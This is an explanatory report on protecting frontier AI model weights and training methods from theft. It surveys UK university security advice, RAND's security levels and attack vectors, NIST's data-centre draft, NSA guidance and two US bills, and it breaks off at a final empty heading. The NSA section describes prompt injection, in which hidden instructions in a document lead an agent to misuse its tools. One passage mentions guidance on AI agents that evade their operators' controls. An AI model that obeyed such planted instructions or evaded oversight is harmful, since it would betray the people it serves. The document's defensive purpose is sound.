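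The founders first put one of themselves in charge of security. She lists the assets whose loss would most harm the company: the model weights, the unpublished results of failed experiments, and the method for producing training data. She leaves out the published patents because anyone can read them.

She then looks into the fund, whose website lists two partners but not the source of their money, so she asks who ultimately owns it and whether any state has a share. She also reads the draft contract to see what the fund would get besides shares, and finds that the fund wants every technical file before it pays. The founders refuse and instead let the fund's engineers choose alloys for the models to assess, which shows that the product works without giving away the weights.

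Under the National Security and Investment Act, an investor needs government approval before taking more than 25% of a company in certain sensitive fields, including AI and advanced materials. The government can also examine smaller stakes, so it could still review the deal if the offer were cut to 24%.

The joint laboratory also concerns the university, because one founder still works there. The university's research office asks who employs the four researchers and learns that their institute also designs military aircraft. The office then consults the Research Collaboration Advice Team (RCAT), a government service that advises research institutions. An adviser explains that Calder may need an export licence to send some of its alloy data abroad, and that giving a foreign colleague remote access to the files can count as sending them.

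The founders settle for a narrower arrangement. The fund gets its approval and its shares, but the joint laboratory works only on a method that Calder has already published, and its network is not connected to Calder's. Staff who travel there take laptops that hold only material for the joint project. Calder checks the employment history and outside funding of everyone who will handle the weights, whatever their nationality. The founders could also have turned the fund down, since the agencies leave that choice to the company unless the law forbids the deal.

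### Advice beyond the documents

The Research Collaboration Advice Team (RCAT), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), has advised institutions since March 2022. It asks researchers to get in touch through their institution's nominated contact. Its advisers keep up a confidential conversation with each research office and tell the rest of government what problems universities are facing.

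Cyber Exchange's *Secure Innovation Personalised Action Plan* describes a free online tool for start-ups, aimed at technology firms with up to 50 employees. A founder answers 25 questions in five to ten minutes and gets a list of actions for the company. The government also pays part of the cost of a security review, in which an approved reviewer compares a company's practices with a framework from NPSA and the NCSC. Innovate UK, the public agency that funds business research, helps run the reviews, according to the UK government.

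The agencies have made short training videos for academics, based on real events at British universities and collected in NPSA's *Implementation Scenario Videos* (2025). They also supply universities with text for their own campaigns. NPSA's *Communications Pack* appeals partly to academics' self-interest, because their careers and reputations depend on their research.

Funders give universities a financial reason to follow advice that is otherwise voluntary. UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, expects the organisations it funds to check their overseas partners. Universities UK, which represents universities, has issued guidelines on the security risks of international work. York St John University's *Research ethics and integrity* page refers researchers to both these guidelines and Trusted Research.

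### Uptake and effect

The Research Collaboration Advice Team (2026) reports that its 13 advisers had worked with more than 155 research institutions by March 2026. They had recorded over 3,800 engagements, including more than 500 cases, or about three cases per institution in four years. University contacts raised most of the detailed cases themselves, which suggests that they find the service useful. Export control is first on the list of the five most common issues, though two of the others are "specific queries" and "other". AI is among the six research topics the team advises on most.

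There is less evidence that the advice makes research safer. RCAT surveyed institutions in 2023, with 90 respondents, and again in 2025. It reports that institutions had become more confident and developed more formal policies, but its 2026 update gives no percentages. Greater confidence does not necessarily make a university harder to exploit. The institutions also rated themselves, and the 2025 survey covered only those already in contact with RCAT.

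The government offered part-funded security reviews to up to 500 start-ups in one year, according to Cyber Exchange's *The Government launches the Secure Innovation Security Review Scheme*. The available figure is for places offered, and far fewer companies may have taken one.

On 30 September 2026 MI5 warned universities about a research funder, the China General Technology Research Institute (CGTRI), whose projects had drawn on the work of over 100 academics in Britain despite the guidance. MI5 said CGTRI existed mainly to improve the spying technology of China's Ministry of State Security. The projects covered AI, cybersecurity and ways of hiding messages, according to The Straits Times' *Britain accuses China of using academics to spy on AI*. China rejected the claims as "imaginary and purely fabricated" (Stan, 2026).

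Some of these projects may be older than Trusted Research. Careful academics could also have missed CGTRI's ties to the ministry, which MI5 says were obscured. A search of public sources cannot find an unpublished link, so the agencies had to disclose this one themselves.

Publishing the alert also changed the academics' legal position. *MI5 Espionage Alert* (2026), by the law firm Kingsley Napley, explains that it is an offence to do something likely to help a foreign intelligence service with its UK-related activities if one knows, or ought reasonably to know, that it will. Academics who keep working with CGTRI can no longer claim ignorance. MI5 told universities to review their links with the institute, trace the ultimate source of money in projects with Chinese institutions, and use RCAT and Trusted Research when planning new ones. The advice is voluntary, but following it would make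 it easier for a university to show that it had taken reasonable care.

### Objections and the agencies' replies

These checks take time that small groups may not have. A four-person company has nobody to spare for a risk register, and a small research office may struggle to trace the owners of a foreign fund. Andrew Hampton, head of New Zealand's domestic intelligence agency, says in GCSB's *NZSIS and NCSC launch security advice for tech start-ups* that the measures are cost-effective and that early security makes a company more attractive to investors and customers. This is plausible for inexpensive measures such as controlling who can open which files, but less convincing when the advice leads a company to refuse its only offer of investment. A free questionnaire or a subsidised review does not make up for that loss.

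The advice may also discourage legitimate collaboration. A researcher who expects weeks of questions may drop a foreign partner without telling anyone, so the lost project goes unrecorded. The agencies say they want international research to continue, and NPSA's *Trusted Research* describes its purpose as supporting it. Security minister Dan Jarvis also called international partnerships "vital" while telling universities to end their arrangements with CGTRI, according to London Loves Business' *British spies warns academics after Chinese intelligence plot uncovered*. RCAT's 2026 update does not include the number of collaborations that institutions continued, changed or abandoned after taking advice, so it is hard to judge whether the service mostly helps projects continue or causes institutions to abandon them.

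Universities may also become suspicious of researchers because of their nationality. NPSA's *Trusted Research Guidance for Senior Leaders* attributes the risk to partners with links to "nations whose democratic and ethical values are different from our own". A head of department could take that as a reason not to hire a Chinese or Iranian scientist. Rejecting someone for their nationality would usually be unlawful in Britain, where equality law treats nationality as part of race. It would also be poor security, because nationality does not show who funds someone's work, and a British academic can take money from a front organisation as easily as anyone else.

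Questions about employers and funding are fairer and more useful, provided that a university asks everyone. MI5's alert partly follows this approach, since it names one institute and accepts that many academics dealt with it in good faith. But MI5 also wants academics to trace the funding of any collaboration with a Chinese institution, which makes extra work for people with Chinese colleagues. RCAT has not answered the charge of discrimination with data, since its update contains no figures on whether some nationalities face more checks or refusals.

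### Advice for frontier AI developers

As of late 2026, neither NPSA nor the NCSC appears to have published a guide specifically for frontier AI developers on protecting their models from theft. The UK Defence Journal mentions separate NCSC guidance on frontier AI security, which may contain some relevant advice. Their American partners NIST, NSA and CISA published practices for these companies in October 2026, but those concern AI agents that evade their operators' controls rather than espionage.

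British advice on AI security has a wider audience. The NCSC co-signed joint technical guidelines in 2023, and DSIT has published the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, a voluntary code for anyone who creates or adapts an AI model. The code calls for "proportionate protection" of confidential training data or model weights, according to Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security with the UK's new code* (2025). The same wording applies to a shop that adapts a small model for its chatbot and to a company whose weights a foreign intelligence service wants, and each has to decide what protection is proportionate.

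Some guidance has "frontier AI" in its title but is for other readers. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026) helps network defenders deal with the software flaws that advanced models can find. In June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies also warned business leaders about attacks using such models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*. Neither covers how developers can protect their models from theft.

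The British government has started research on preventing the theft of model weights. In *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026), DSIT, the NCSC and the government's AI Security Institute asked companies and researchers in January how to protect the weights without slowing down the computers that use them. They proposed eight areas of research, including hardware that protects data while a chip is processing it and better monitoring of the fast connections between chips, which an intruder could use to move around or to copy data out. Respondents had a month to send up to five pages, without classified information or sensitive security details. The agencies said they might publish a short summary that did not attribute the responses.

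Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, believes that developers' current protections cannot stop a hostile state from stealing unreleased models, according to UA.News' *Britain to strengthen cyber defences and AI safety*, which summarises a Guardian report. He cited an incident at OpenAI in which outside researchers, testing its systems with permission, reported that they could potentially access a broad range of information. OpenAI replied that it protects its models with several layers of security, including encryption and continuous monitoring.

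## RAND's security levels for model weights

Geoffrey Irving and OpenAI disagreed about whether developers' protections could stop a hostile state. Outsiders cannot easily judge such a dispute, because neither side has to specify how hard the state would try or what "protected" means. The main public scale for such judgments is in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by RAND, an American non-profit that studies public policy. The report grades attackers by ability and describes the protection a developer needs against each grade. Donations rather than a government contract paid for the work. An equivalent from the NSA, a playbook for AI developers, is still a proposal.

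### Who wrote the scale, and from what

Five RAND researchers wrote the report with Dan Lahav, who heads an AI security company now called Irregular. They wanted to give developers and policymakers a common vocabulary, since each developer had its own idea of which attackers to worry about and what would stop them. RAND considers these differences reasonable as long as a theft would hurt only the company. But a stolen model might also endanger the public, and in that case officials need to know what protection a company's security promises would provide.

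The researchers interviewed 32 people. Six worked on information security for government national security bodies, six were prominent in the security industry, and two specialised in insider threats. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and four were independent experts who had worked at such companies. RAND also thanks Irving himself and Anne Neuberger, who had spoken for the NSA about the APT29 advisory. The interviews let officials contribute what they knew without their agencies publishing anything. RAND warns that its experts sometimes disagreed sharply and that not all of them support every recommendation.

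The report covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of model weights. It leaves out other threats, such as sabotage of training data and misuse of a model by paying customers. RAND chose the weights partly because they contain the results of so much spending. It cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The weights are also easier to guard because they run to terabytes and most people who use a model never need to read the file.

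### Five kinds of attacker and five levels

RAND sorts attacks into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the resources and skills behind them. Each category includes all the abilities of the ones below it. The security levels, SL1 to SL5, match these categories one to one, so a developer at SL3 should be able to stop an OC3 attack.

| Level | Attack it is meant to stop | Examples |
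|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateur attempts | Hobbyists, or experienced hackers who try the same attack on everyone |
| SL2 | OC2: opportunistic efforts by professionals | Individual professional hackers, or capable groups that are not trying very hard |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state-level attackers | An intelligence service for which the weights are one target among many |
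| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | An intelligence service that assigns a dedicated team to one developer and builds tools for the job |

The categories describe operations, so the same organisation can fall into more than one. A skilled criminal group counts as OC2 when it attacks whoever is easiest to reach and as OC3 when it targets one particular company. An intelligence service can mount an OC4 or an OC5 operation, though RAND says even the most advanced states rarely attempt OC5. Whether a developer could keep out China or Russia therefore depends on how much either country wants that developer's model.

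The third category has the most varied attackers. It includes skilled criminal gangs that must find their own way in and disgruntled engineers who already have a login but may know little about hacking. RAND admits that a single scale simplifies such differences and advises developers to adjust their defences if the attackers they fear do not fit a category well.

### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

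RAND catalogues 38 attack vectors (ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights) in nine groups. Some are familiar, such as guessing a password or exploiting outdated software. An attacker can also bribe an employee, get a spy hired, tamper with a supplier's code, or pick up the faint signals that running equipment gives off. The most extreme are an armed break-in and a military takeover. Unusual attacks need not be expensive. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give its owner full remote control of a device.

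RAND included attacks in its catalogue on one of three grounds. Usually, the researchers found evidence that someone had carried out the attack successfully on a real system. They also included attacks, several specific to AI, that most of the experts who commented thought were at an early stage but likely. For a small number of advanced methods used by states, several experts testified to real cases for which there was no public evidence. RAND gives similar examples where it lacks direct evidence, but outsiders have to rely on the experts' testimony for these cases.

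The researchers then rated how feasible each vector was for each category of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Experts gave first estimates, commented on draft scores and discussed them at workshops. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. The published scores are rough averages, and the researchers discarded any estimate that known cases contradicted.

A score describes one operation against an ordinary technology company with SL1 protection, carried out by whichever attacker in the category is best at that method. The operation succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several further steps remain. RAND adds that the chance of at least one success grows with the number of attempts. For example, if 20 groups each try once, independently, with a 5% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at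 least one succeeds is about 64%.

Experts agreed much more about ordinary hacking than about spying, physical intrusion and attacks through suppliers, and more about weaker attackers than about states. They disagreed especially about how easily attackers could obtain large numbers of "zero-days", software flaws unknown to the vendor. The scale is therefore least certain at the top, where the threat from foreign intelligence services is greatest.

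RAND suspects that its scores are, if anything, too low. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. States can also reuse tools they have already built at little cost, so judging an attack by the cost of developing it from scratch makes it look rarer than it is.

### What a developer has to do at each level

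The scores helped RAND assign protective measures to security levels. A measure generally belongs to the lowest level at which attackers score above 1 for the attack it defends against. For example, if a vector scores 1 for criminals and insiders but 3 for a standard state operation, the defence against it first appears at SL4. Eight of the 38 vectors are infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for states. The researchers also considered how measures work together and whether a second layer would still work if the first failed, and they revised the lists with the experts.

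A company can mostly reach SL1 by using modern commercial products sensibly. At this level, the company restricts and records access to sensitive files, requires two-factor authentication, trains new staff in basic security and encrypts the weights as best it can. SL2 requires good industry practice throughout the company. The weights stay on servers, outside reviewers test the defences, and qualified staff are always available to respond to an incident. RAND does not count insiders among the threats SL2 should stop, although it considers them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

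At SL3, a developer has to assume the attacker already has some access. Fewer people are allowed access to the weights, some sensitive actions need more than one person's approval, and the company runs a programme to detect malicious insiders. It also sets up honeypots, which are decoy systems that no employee has reason to open, so any activity there is suspicious. An elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the company's designs and code simulates attacks. Two independent layers of security protect the weights, so one failure does not expose them.

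To defend against the most capable states, RAND recommends starting early on measures that could take years. One is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At one megabit per second, copying a terabyte would take about three months, but the model's written answers are small enough that they could still get through. RAND also suggests special hardware that runs the model without ever releasing the weights, and completely isolated networks for training and research.

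### Following one attack through the levels

One of the 38 vectors is the existence of additional, less secure copies of sensitive data. Suppose a researcher copies a model's weights to a test server to investigate a fault and forgets to delete them. An intruder who finds the test server can steal the weights without breaking into the developer's well-guarded main store. RAND therefore lists this vector among the ways of bypassing a security system.

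At SL1, a copy of the weights might go unnoticed. The company should restrict access to sensitive assets and encrypt the weights, but RAND doesn't require it to track every copy at this level. SL2 requires the company to regulate and monitor copies of the weights across its network, keep them off staff laptops, and hold the encryption keys in a dedicated key management system. RAND regards gathering all copies onto a few monitored machines as critical because many other protections depend on it. For example, a company can't monitor who opens the weights if it doesn't know where they are.

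SL3 removes most of the reasons for making the copy. The company centrally manages all storage of the weights and keeps them on dedicated devices. Authorised researchers work with the weights through software that carries out a task and returns the result, which makes copying the file less likely. The researcher in the example could run her tests through that software and would have to go through a strict approval procedure for anything more.

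In its overview, RAND describes each measure in a phrase or a sentence, without specifying products or settings. A separate RAND guide is laid out more like an auditor's checklist, with a code for each control, a list of the threats it reduces and a reason for including it. Under control MW.ACA-1, for instance, developers should encrypt model weights and let only authorised staff access them, to protect against model theft and several related attacks. Developers choose how to do this, so the control gives attackers little to use, if public control lists help attackers at all.

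### The SL3 control list of August 2026

The 2024 measures were too loosely worded for an auditor to check one by one, and RAND said they were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Lahav's company, Irregular, also described them as "preliminary" in its *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND has since worked out the third level in much more detail in *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, which lists 262 security controls against organised cybercrime and insiders.

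RAND adapted the controls from Special Publication 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems. The catalogue is too broad for any organisation to adopt whole, so NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* offers three selections, for systems where a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact. An organisation picks one and tailors it to its circumstances. A group of organisations with unusual needs can also write a shared, customised selection called an "overlay". RAND's list serves a similar purpose for frontier AI developers, but it is based on the attacker a developer wants to stop rather than the damage a breach would do.

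The 262 controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. The 2024 catalogue lists 38 vectors, eight of which only states can manage, leaving 30 that other attackers could use. Because 31 is one more than that, RAND must have changed either the list or its view of what criminals and insiders can do.

American government contractors already have to implement controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. A developer that sells to the government may therefore have staff and auditors who know them. It can reuse some of its existing compliance evidence and concentrate on the controls specific to model weights.

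RAND designed the controls for developers to introduce in stages over six to 12 months. This is RAND's own estimate, and much depends on where a developer starts. One that already keeps its weights on a few monitored machines has less to do than one whose researchers have copied them freely. The estimate roughly fits RAND's view in 2024 that developers could carry out most of its urgent recommendations within about a year. Developers had not fully done so at the time.

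State operations fall under SL4 and SL5, not SL3. A laboratory with all 262 controls in place would still have less protection than RAND thinks necessary against a group like APT29. But the controls would make spying harder for a state, because spies often pose as employees or take over their accounts. RAND points out that measures against dishonest insiders also work against outsiders who pretend to be insiders.

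### Why know-how is harder to protect

Even if a developer secures its weights, a rival could steal the methods used to produce them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's 2024 work to these methods. It cites an estimate that the computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer with the newest methods could get nearly three times as much from the same chips as it could a year earlier. A rival that stole several years' worth of methods would need much less hardware to train a comparable model.

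The SL3 approach to weights does not carry over to ideas, because a researcher can run a model through controlled software without holding the file but cannot apply a training method without knowing it. She can then accidentally reveal it by discussing her work at a conference or leaving her screen visible to a visitor. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors, and the experts they consulted rated human spying and weaknesses in staff and procedures as highly feasible for every category of attacker, including amateurs.

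The researchers propose five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five categories. Their main principle is compartmentalisation, which means dividing a project so that few people know all of it. One team might know how a developer selects its training data and another how it adjusts the training procedure, while only a handful of people know how the two fit together. An employee who leaves or is recruited by a foreign intelligence service can then reveal only part of the method.

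The first two insight levels consist of ordinary good practice. At the third, the developer formally classifies its information, divides its networks, checks its suppliers and looks for insider threats. At the fourth and fifth, staff might have to pass vetting to government standards, work in shielded and isolated rooms, and accept limits on travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that companies could do all of this without government help.

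Protecting an insight also means protecting the models that use it, because someone with the weights can work out some of the methods behind them. But weights and insights need not have the same security level. A developer might protect its weights at the fourth level and its insights only at the second if it thinks attackers mainly want the weights. RAND leaves developers to decide which insights are worth protecting and from whom.

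### NIST's draft for AI data centres

Developers often keep their weights in data centres that other companies run, so the operator's security matters as well as their own. NIST has drafted guidance on this in Special Publication 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, in response to a request in the White House's AI Action Plan. The draft compares an AI data centre with a supercomputing centre, identifies where the AI centre faces new threats, and recommends basic safeguards. It is voluntary for private companies, but Mondaq points out that earlier NIST publications became compulsory for government contractors and that this one could also appear in contracts.

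NIST divides responsibility between the data centre operator, its customers and the model owners, but according to Mondaq it focuses mostly on the operator. Some of the threats come from scale, as when a developer trains one model at several sites and data passes between them over public high-speed networks, where an attacker could intercept or alter it. NIST also considers malicious insiders, firmware tampering and customers who share machines, and says data centres should try to detect distillation.

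The draft recommends that operators closely monitor the gateway through which requests reach a model, check every user and device repeatedly, and give each only the access it needs. NIST also discusses confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted or isolated even while a chip is processing it. RAND recommended this in 2024 to secure weights in use, but warned that it was harder to introduce than its other priorities. NIST wants a person to be involved in critical decisions, such as releasing a model to users.

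The draft leaves out the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the staff, which NIST plans to cover in a related project. An operator could therefore follow the whole draft and still be vulnerable to break-ins and to insiders, whom RAND's experts generally agreed were a significant risk. Comments closed on 25 September 2026, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version.

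### Who uses the levels

In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI published policies that tied stronger security to more dangerous models. RAND found that such policies did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures, and offered its levels as a rough blueprint. Google DeepMind used the levels in its 2024 Frontier Safety Framework, which described the first step above ordinary company security as approximately RAND's third level. Google DeepMind therefore found the scale useful for stating an aim, but the framework is not evidence that the company has the measures in place.

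Under Europe's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most capable models are to specify which attackers their security should stop, and they must include insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. SL3 is meant to stop roughly the same attackers, so a developer could use RAND's control list to help meet the code, but signing the code does not give a company an SL3 rating.

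Work on SL5 has also begun. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) argue that frontier developers need standards that are written for AI data centres, can be updated, and interfere with productive work as little as possible. They define SL5 as protection that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by the most capable states. Even people working on SL5 therefore claim less for it than RAND claimed for its first three levels, which it said would "likely" thwart their attackers.

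RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a data center design that RAND says would reach SL5. These sites would only run finished models. Each site is split into zones, and data passes between some of them through data diodes, devices that physically allow it to travel in only one direction. For the most sensitive components, engineers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that a design meets its specification.

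RAND says developers could build such a centre today with proven technology. In 2024 it said that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and that the necessary measures might take five years. The two statements are compatible because the proposed centre has very limited connections, fixed software and few visitors. RAND recommends it for trial projects and for national security and emergency response, where users may accept those limits. The centre would not suit a public chatbot or a laboratory that changes its models every day. RAND also wants detailed designs and prototypes as the next step, so its confidence is based more on the individual technologies than on a working centre.

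### Objections to the levels

The higher levels are expensive, and a company that pays for them may fall behind competitors that do not. RAND argues that developers should therefore match the level to the model. Guarding weights that the company has already published is pointless, as is spending heavily on a model whose abilities are available elsewhere. SL3 may be a reasonable added expense for a model that cost $100 million to train. SL5 is harder for a company to justify, because the company pays for it while much of the benefit goes to the public. A developer acting only in its own interest will probably spend too little, so RAND doubts that the most advanced measures will appear unless someone outside the companies asks for them.

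Researchers may also work more slowly if they need approval for tasks they used to do alone. RAND argues that most uses of a model do not require free access to the weights, so controlled software need not get in the way much. But someone studying a model's internals may need the access that SL3 restricts. Protecting research insights slows work even more, because compartments separate people who could have solved each other's problems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept this, and expect security to conflict with productivity more for insights than for weights.

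Ratings are also hard to test, which is a more basic problem. RAND based its scores on expert opinion, and a developer that has suffered no known theft may be secure, lucky or unaware that someone has already copied its model. Hired attackers can show that a defence fails, but if they do not get in, a foreign service with more time and better tools still might. RAND also acknowledges that a fixed list of measures can draw attention away from a company's particular weaknesses. The levels are still useful for planning because a company's claim to meet one is specific enough to challenge, unlike a claim of "industry-leading security". If a company says it is at SL3, an outsider can ask where it keeps its weights and who may approve access to them.

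So far, developers can largely assess their own security. A company might call a half-finished insider programme complete, or assess its main data centre but leave out its test servers. The 262 controls make this harder, but only if the company lets an auditor in. To study how the United States could enforce security standards for AI, RAND looked at how regulators enforce them at nuclear, chemical and health care organisations. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that the defence department, the intelligence agencies, CAISI and federally funded research centres agree on guidelines for protecting weights and try them out in a government facility. Developers could then see what the measures cost in practice, and intelligence officers could test them with methods that no hired team has.

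## Public guidance from the NSA and NIST to AI developers

RAND had to learn about state attackers from interviews and public cases, while the NSA tracks them as part of its work. The NSA has published AI security advice since 2024, but mostly for organisations that use AI models rather than those that build them. In December 2025 Congress ordered the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft by foreign states. In autumn 2026 the agency helped write two documents for frontier AI developers. The first was the September advisory on distillation, and the second, published in October with NIST and CISA, deals with AI agents that escape their developers' control.

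### Information sheets from the NSA's AI center

The NSA opened its AI Security Center in September 2023 as part of its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with private companies. The AI Security Center's tasks are to detect and counter weaknesses in AI, to work with industry, national laboratories, universities and some foreign partners, and to promote good security practice (NSA, 2024). It publishes advice as cybersecurity information sheets, which allied agencies often sign.

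The first sheet, *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, came out in April 2024. The NSA wrote it for defence companies and the owners of national security systems, the networks that carry classified information or serve the military and intelligence agencies. The NSA assumed that these readers would run AI systems "designed and developed by an external entity". For example, a defence contractor that uses a model it bought to summarise maintenance reports has to make sure that the model file it installed is the one the developer released, that outsiders cannot query the model, and that the reports stay inside the network.

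*AI Data Security* followed in May 2025, for organisations that already use AI or plan to. NSA (2025) lists three risks to the data behind an AI system: unreliable data from suppliers, deliberate changes by attackers, and data drift, in which the data a system processes in use gradually stops resembling the data it was trained on. The agencies advise organisations to record where their data came from, keep it on infrastructure they trust, and digitally sign each approved version. A digital signature is a code computed from a file with a secret key, and it no longer matches if anyone changes the file.

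In spring 2026 the center turned to AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software. Agencies from all the Five Eyes countries released *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* on 30 April. They told organisations to introduce agents gradually, keep reassessing the threats and make sure people stay in charge (Edwards, 2026, *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*).

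Three weeks later the center issued a more technical sheet on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for messages between AI systems and other services. With MCP an agent can look up a customer in a database and then send that customer an email. The agent chooses which tools to use as it works, and a tool may accept a request just because it came from the agent. An attacker could therefore hide instructions in a document the agent reads and get it to misuse a tool that would have rejected the same request from a stranger. *NSA Urges Stronger Security Measures for Model Context Protocol Deployments* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the NSA still considers ordinary safeguards essential, such as checking logins and incoming data. But the agency warned that organisations cannot solve these problems by patching one machine at a time and have to look at everything the protocol connects.

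| Sheet | Who signed it with the NSA | Intended readers | Main advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, April 2024 | CISA, the FBI, and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK | Defence companies and owners of national security systems that run other people's AI | Secure the surrounding network, check the model before use, restrict access, monitor its behaviour |
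| *AI Data Security*, May 2025 | CISA, the FBI, and the cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the UK | The defence department, defence companies and others that use AI or plan to | Track where data comes from, sign approved versions, use trusted infrastructure |
| *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, April 2026 | Agencies of the other four Five Eyes countries | Critical infrastructure and defence organisations that adopt agents | Introduce agents in stages, with monitoring and human oversight |
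| Sheet on the Model Context Protocol, May 2026 | Jamison names no co-signers | Organisations that run MCP, researchers and standards bodies | Examine the whole chain of connected tools before relying on it |

### What the sheets offer a developer guarding its weights

A frontier AI developer can use some of this advice because it also runs its own models for customers. The NSA added in 2024 that the first sheet would suit anyone who runs AI in a high-threat, high-value environment. In a brief passage on weights, that sheet advises operators to store them in an isolated part of the network or in tamper-resistant hardware, and to limit what a model's interface reveals. Signed datasets would help a developer notice if an intruder had altered its training data. The MCP sheet matters to any developer that lets agents search its own code and files, since an attacker who manipulated one of those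 agents might reach that material without breaking in.

But protecting weights is harder for a developer than for the readers the NSA had in mind. A defence contractor can tightly restrict access to a model it has bought, because hardly anyone there needs to open the file. A developer's researchers constantly produce new versions, copy them between machines, and study their internals. The developer has to let them all work with the weights while making it difficult for any of them to take a copy. RAND's SL3 measures address that problem. The NSA's sheets on data, agents and MCP do not, and none of them covers keeping algorithmic insights secret.

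The sheets also lack a scale of attackers like RAND's, though the NSA is well placed to provide one. In 2024 the NSA planned further sheets on data security, content authenticity, model security, identity management, testing, incident response and recovery. It published one on data security in 2025. Model security, the planned topic closest to the theft of weights, is not the main subject of any of the three later sheets in the table.

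### Two bills on theft from AI developers

In 2025, members of Congress from both parties proposed that the NSA write guidance specifically about theft. Representative Darin LaHood and three colleagues introduced H.R. 3919, the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), in the House on 11 June. Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly introduced a companion bill, S. 3202, the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025), on 19 November. Each bill went to its chamber's intelligence committee.

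Both bills concern advanced AI that the NSA's director considers a grave threat to national security if stolen. Their examples are systems that match or exceed human experts in areas such as biological weapons, offensive hacking and AI self-improvement. The bills define theft broadly to include copying weights, architectures or core algorithmic insights, whether through hacking, insiders, the faint signals that equipment gives off, or "exploitation of public interfaces". That last phrase could cover distillation, in which the attacker doesn't have to break into the developer's network.

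#### What the guidance would contain

The House bill would have the NSA produce an "AI Security Playbook". The agency would identify vulnerabilities at AI developers and data centres, especially vulnerabilities that ordinary computer systems do not have. It would also identify which components and insights would help an attacker most, and describe how to detect, prevent and respond to attacks.

The playbook would also have to cover whether some levels of security require substantial government involvement, and how that involvement would work. The NSA would describe a hypothetical project to build advanced AI in a highly secure government environment, with vetted staff, protected weights, strict access controls and defences against spies. RAND's researchers also questioned whether companies could reach the top levels alone. The bill states that the clause on government involvement does not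 authorise any regulation.

The Senate bill leaves out the government project but includes most of its security measures in the guidance for everyone, so developers would get advice on protecting weights, vetting staff, controlling network access and resisting espionage. The House bill requires the NSA to cover several of these topics only in its description of the government project. The Senate bill is more useful to a company that wants to improve its security now, while the House bill would help Congress decide whether companies should be doing this work on their own.

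The senators also added sabotage and the AI supply chain, which they define to include training data, software frameworks and the computers that run models. A document only about theft could have missed an attacker who corrupts a rival's training data without copying anything.

#### Whom the NSA would have to consult

Both bills require the NSA to talk to prominent AI developers and researchers. It would review companies' security documents, interview experts, hold roundtables and visit the facilities where developers build AI. This would put its advice in front of people who know which measures would stop research from getting done. The Senate bill limits the document review to publicly available material. The House bill has no such limit, but it does not give the NSA power to demand private documents.

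The NSA would also have to work with a federally funded research centre that has studied how to secure AI models against attacks by states. RAND runs several federally funded centres and fits the description well, though neither bill names it. The Senate bill adds the national laboratories and university research centres. Under that bill, the director would also have to consult other agencies as appropriate, including NIST's centre, the homeland security and defence departments, and the office that controls technology exports. Consulting NIST would reduce the risk that the two agencies give developers conflicting advice.

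The House bill exempts the consultations from the federal law on advisory committees, which generally requires open meetings and public records. Companies would be reluctant to describe their weaknesses in an open meeting, but the exemption would also make it harder for outsiders to see how much the companies had shaped the advice.

#### Deadlines and versions

The House bill sets deadlines of 90 days after enactment for a progress report to the intelligence committees and 270 days for a final one. The Senate bill allows 180 and 365 days.

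The final report would have a public version and an unclassified version for "relevant individuals", including people in companies. The NSA could also add a classified annex for readers with a clearance. The public version might, for example, advise developers to cap large transfers out of their networks. The version for selected recipients might describe how intruders have got around such caps, and the annex might name the intelligence service responsible and explain how the NSA found out. Neither bill specifies who would choose the relevant individuals or what would stop recipients from passing the document on. The agency could have used TLP:AMBER or a similar label to restrict sharing.

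In the House bill, the unclassified part contains "general guidelines and best practices", while detailed methods and intelligence assessments may go into the annex. A developer without cleared staff might therefore learn little beyond what is already in the information sheets. The Senate bill requires detailed best practices in unclassified form. It also requires classified materials for briefing "service providers", an undefined term that presumably includes the cloud companies that store models for developers.

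### What became law

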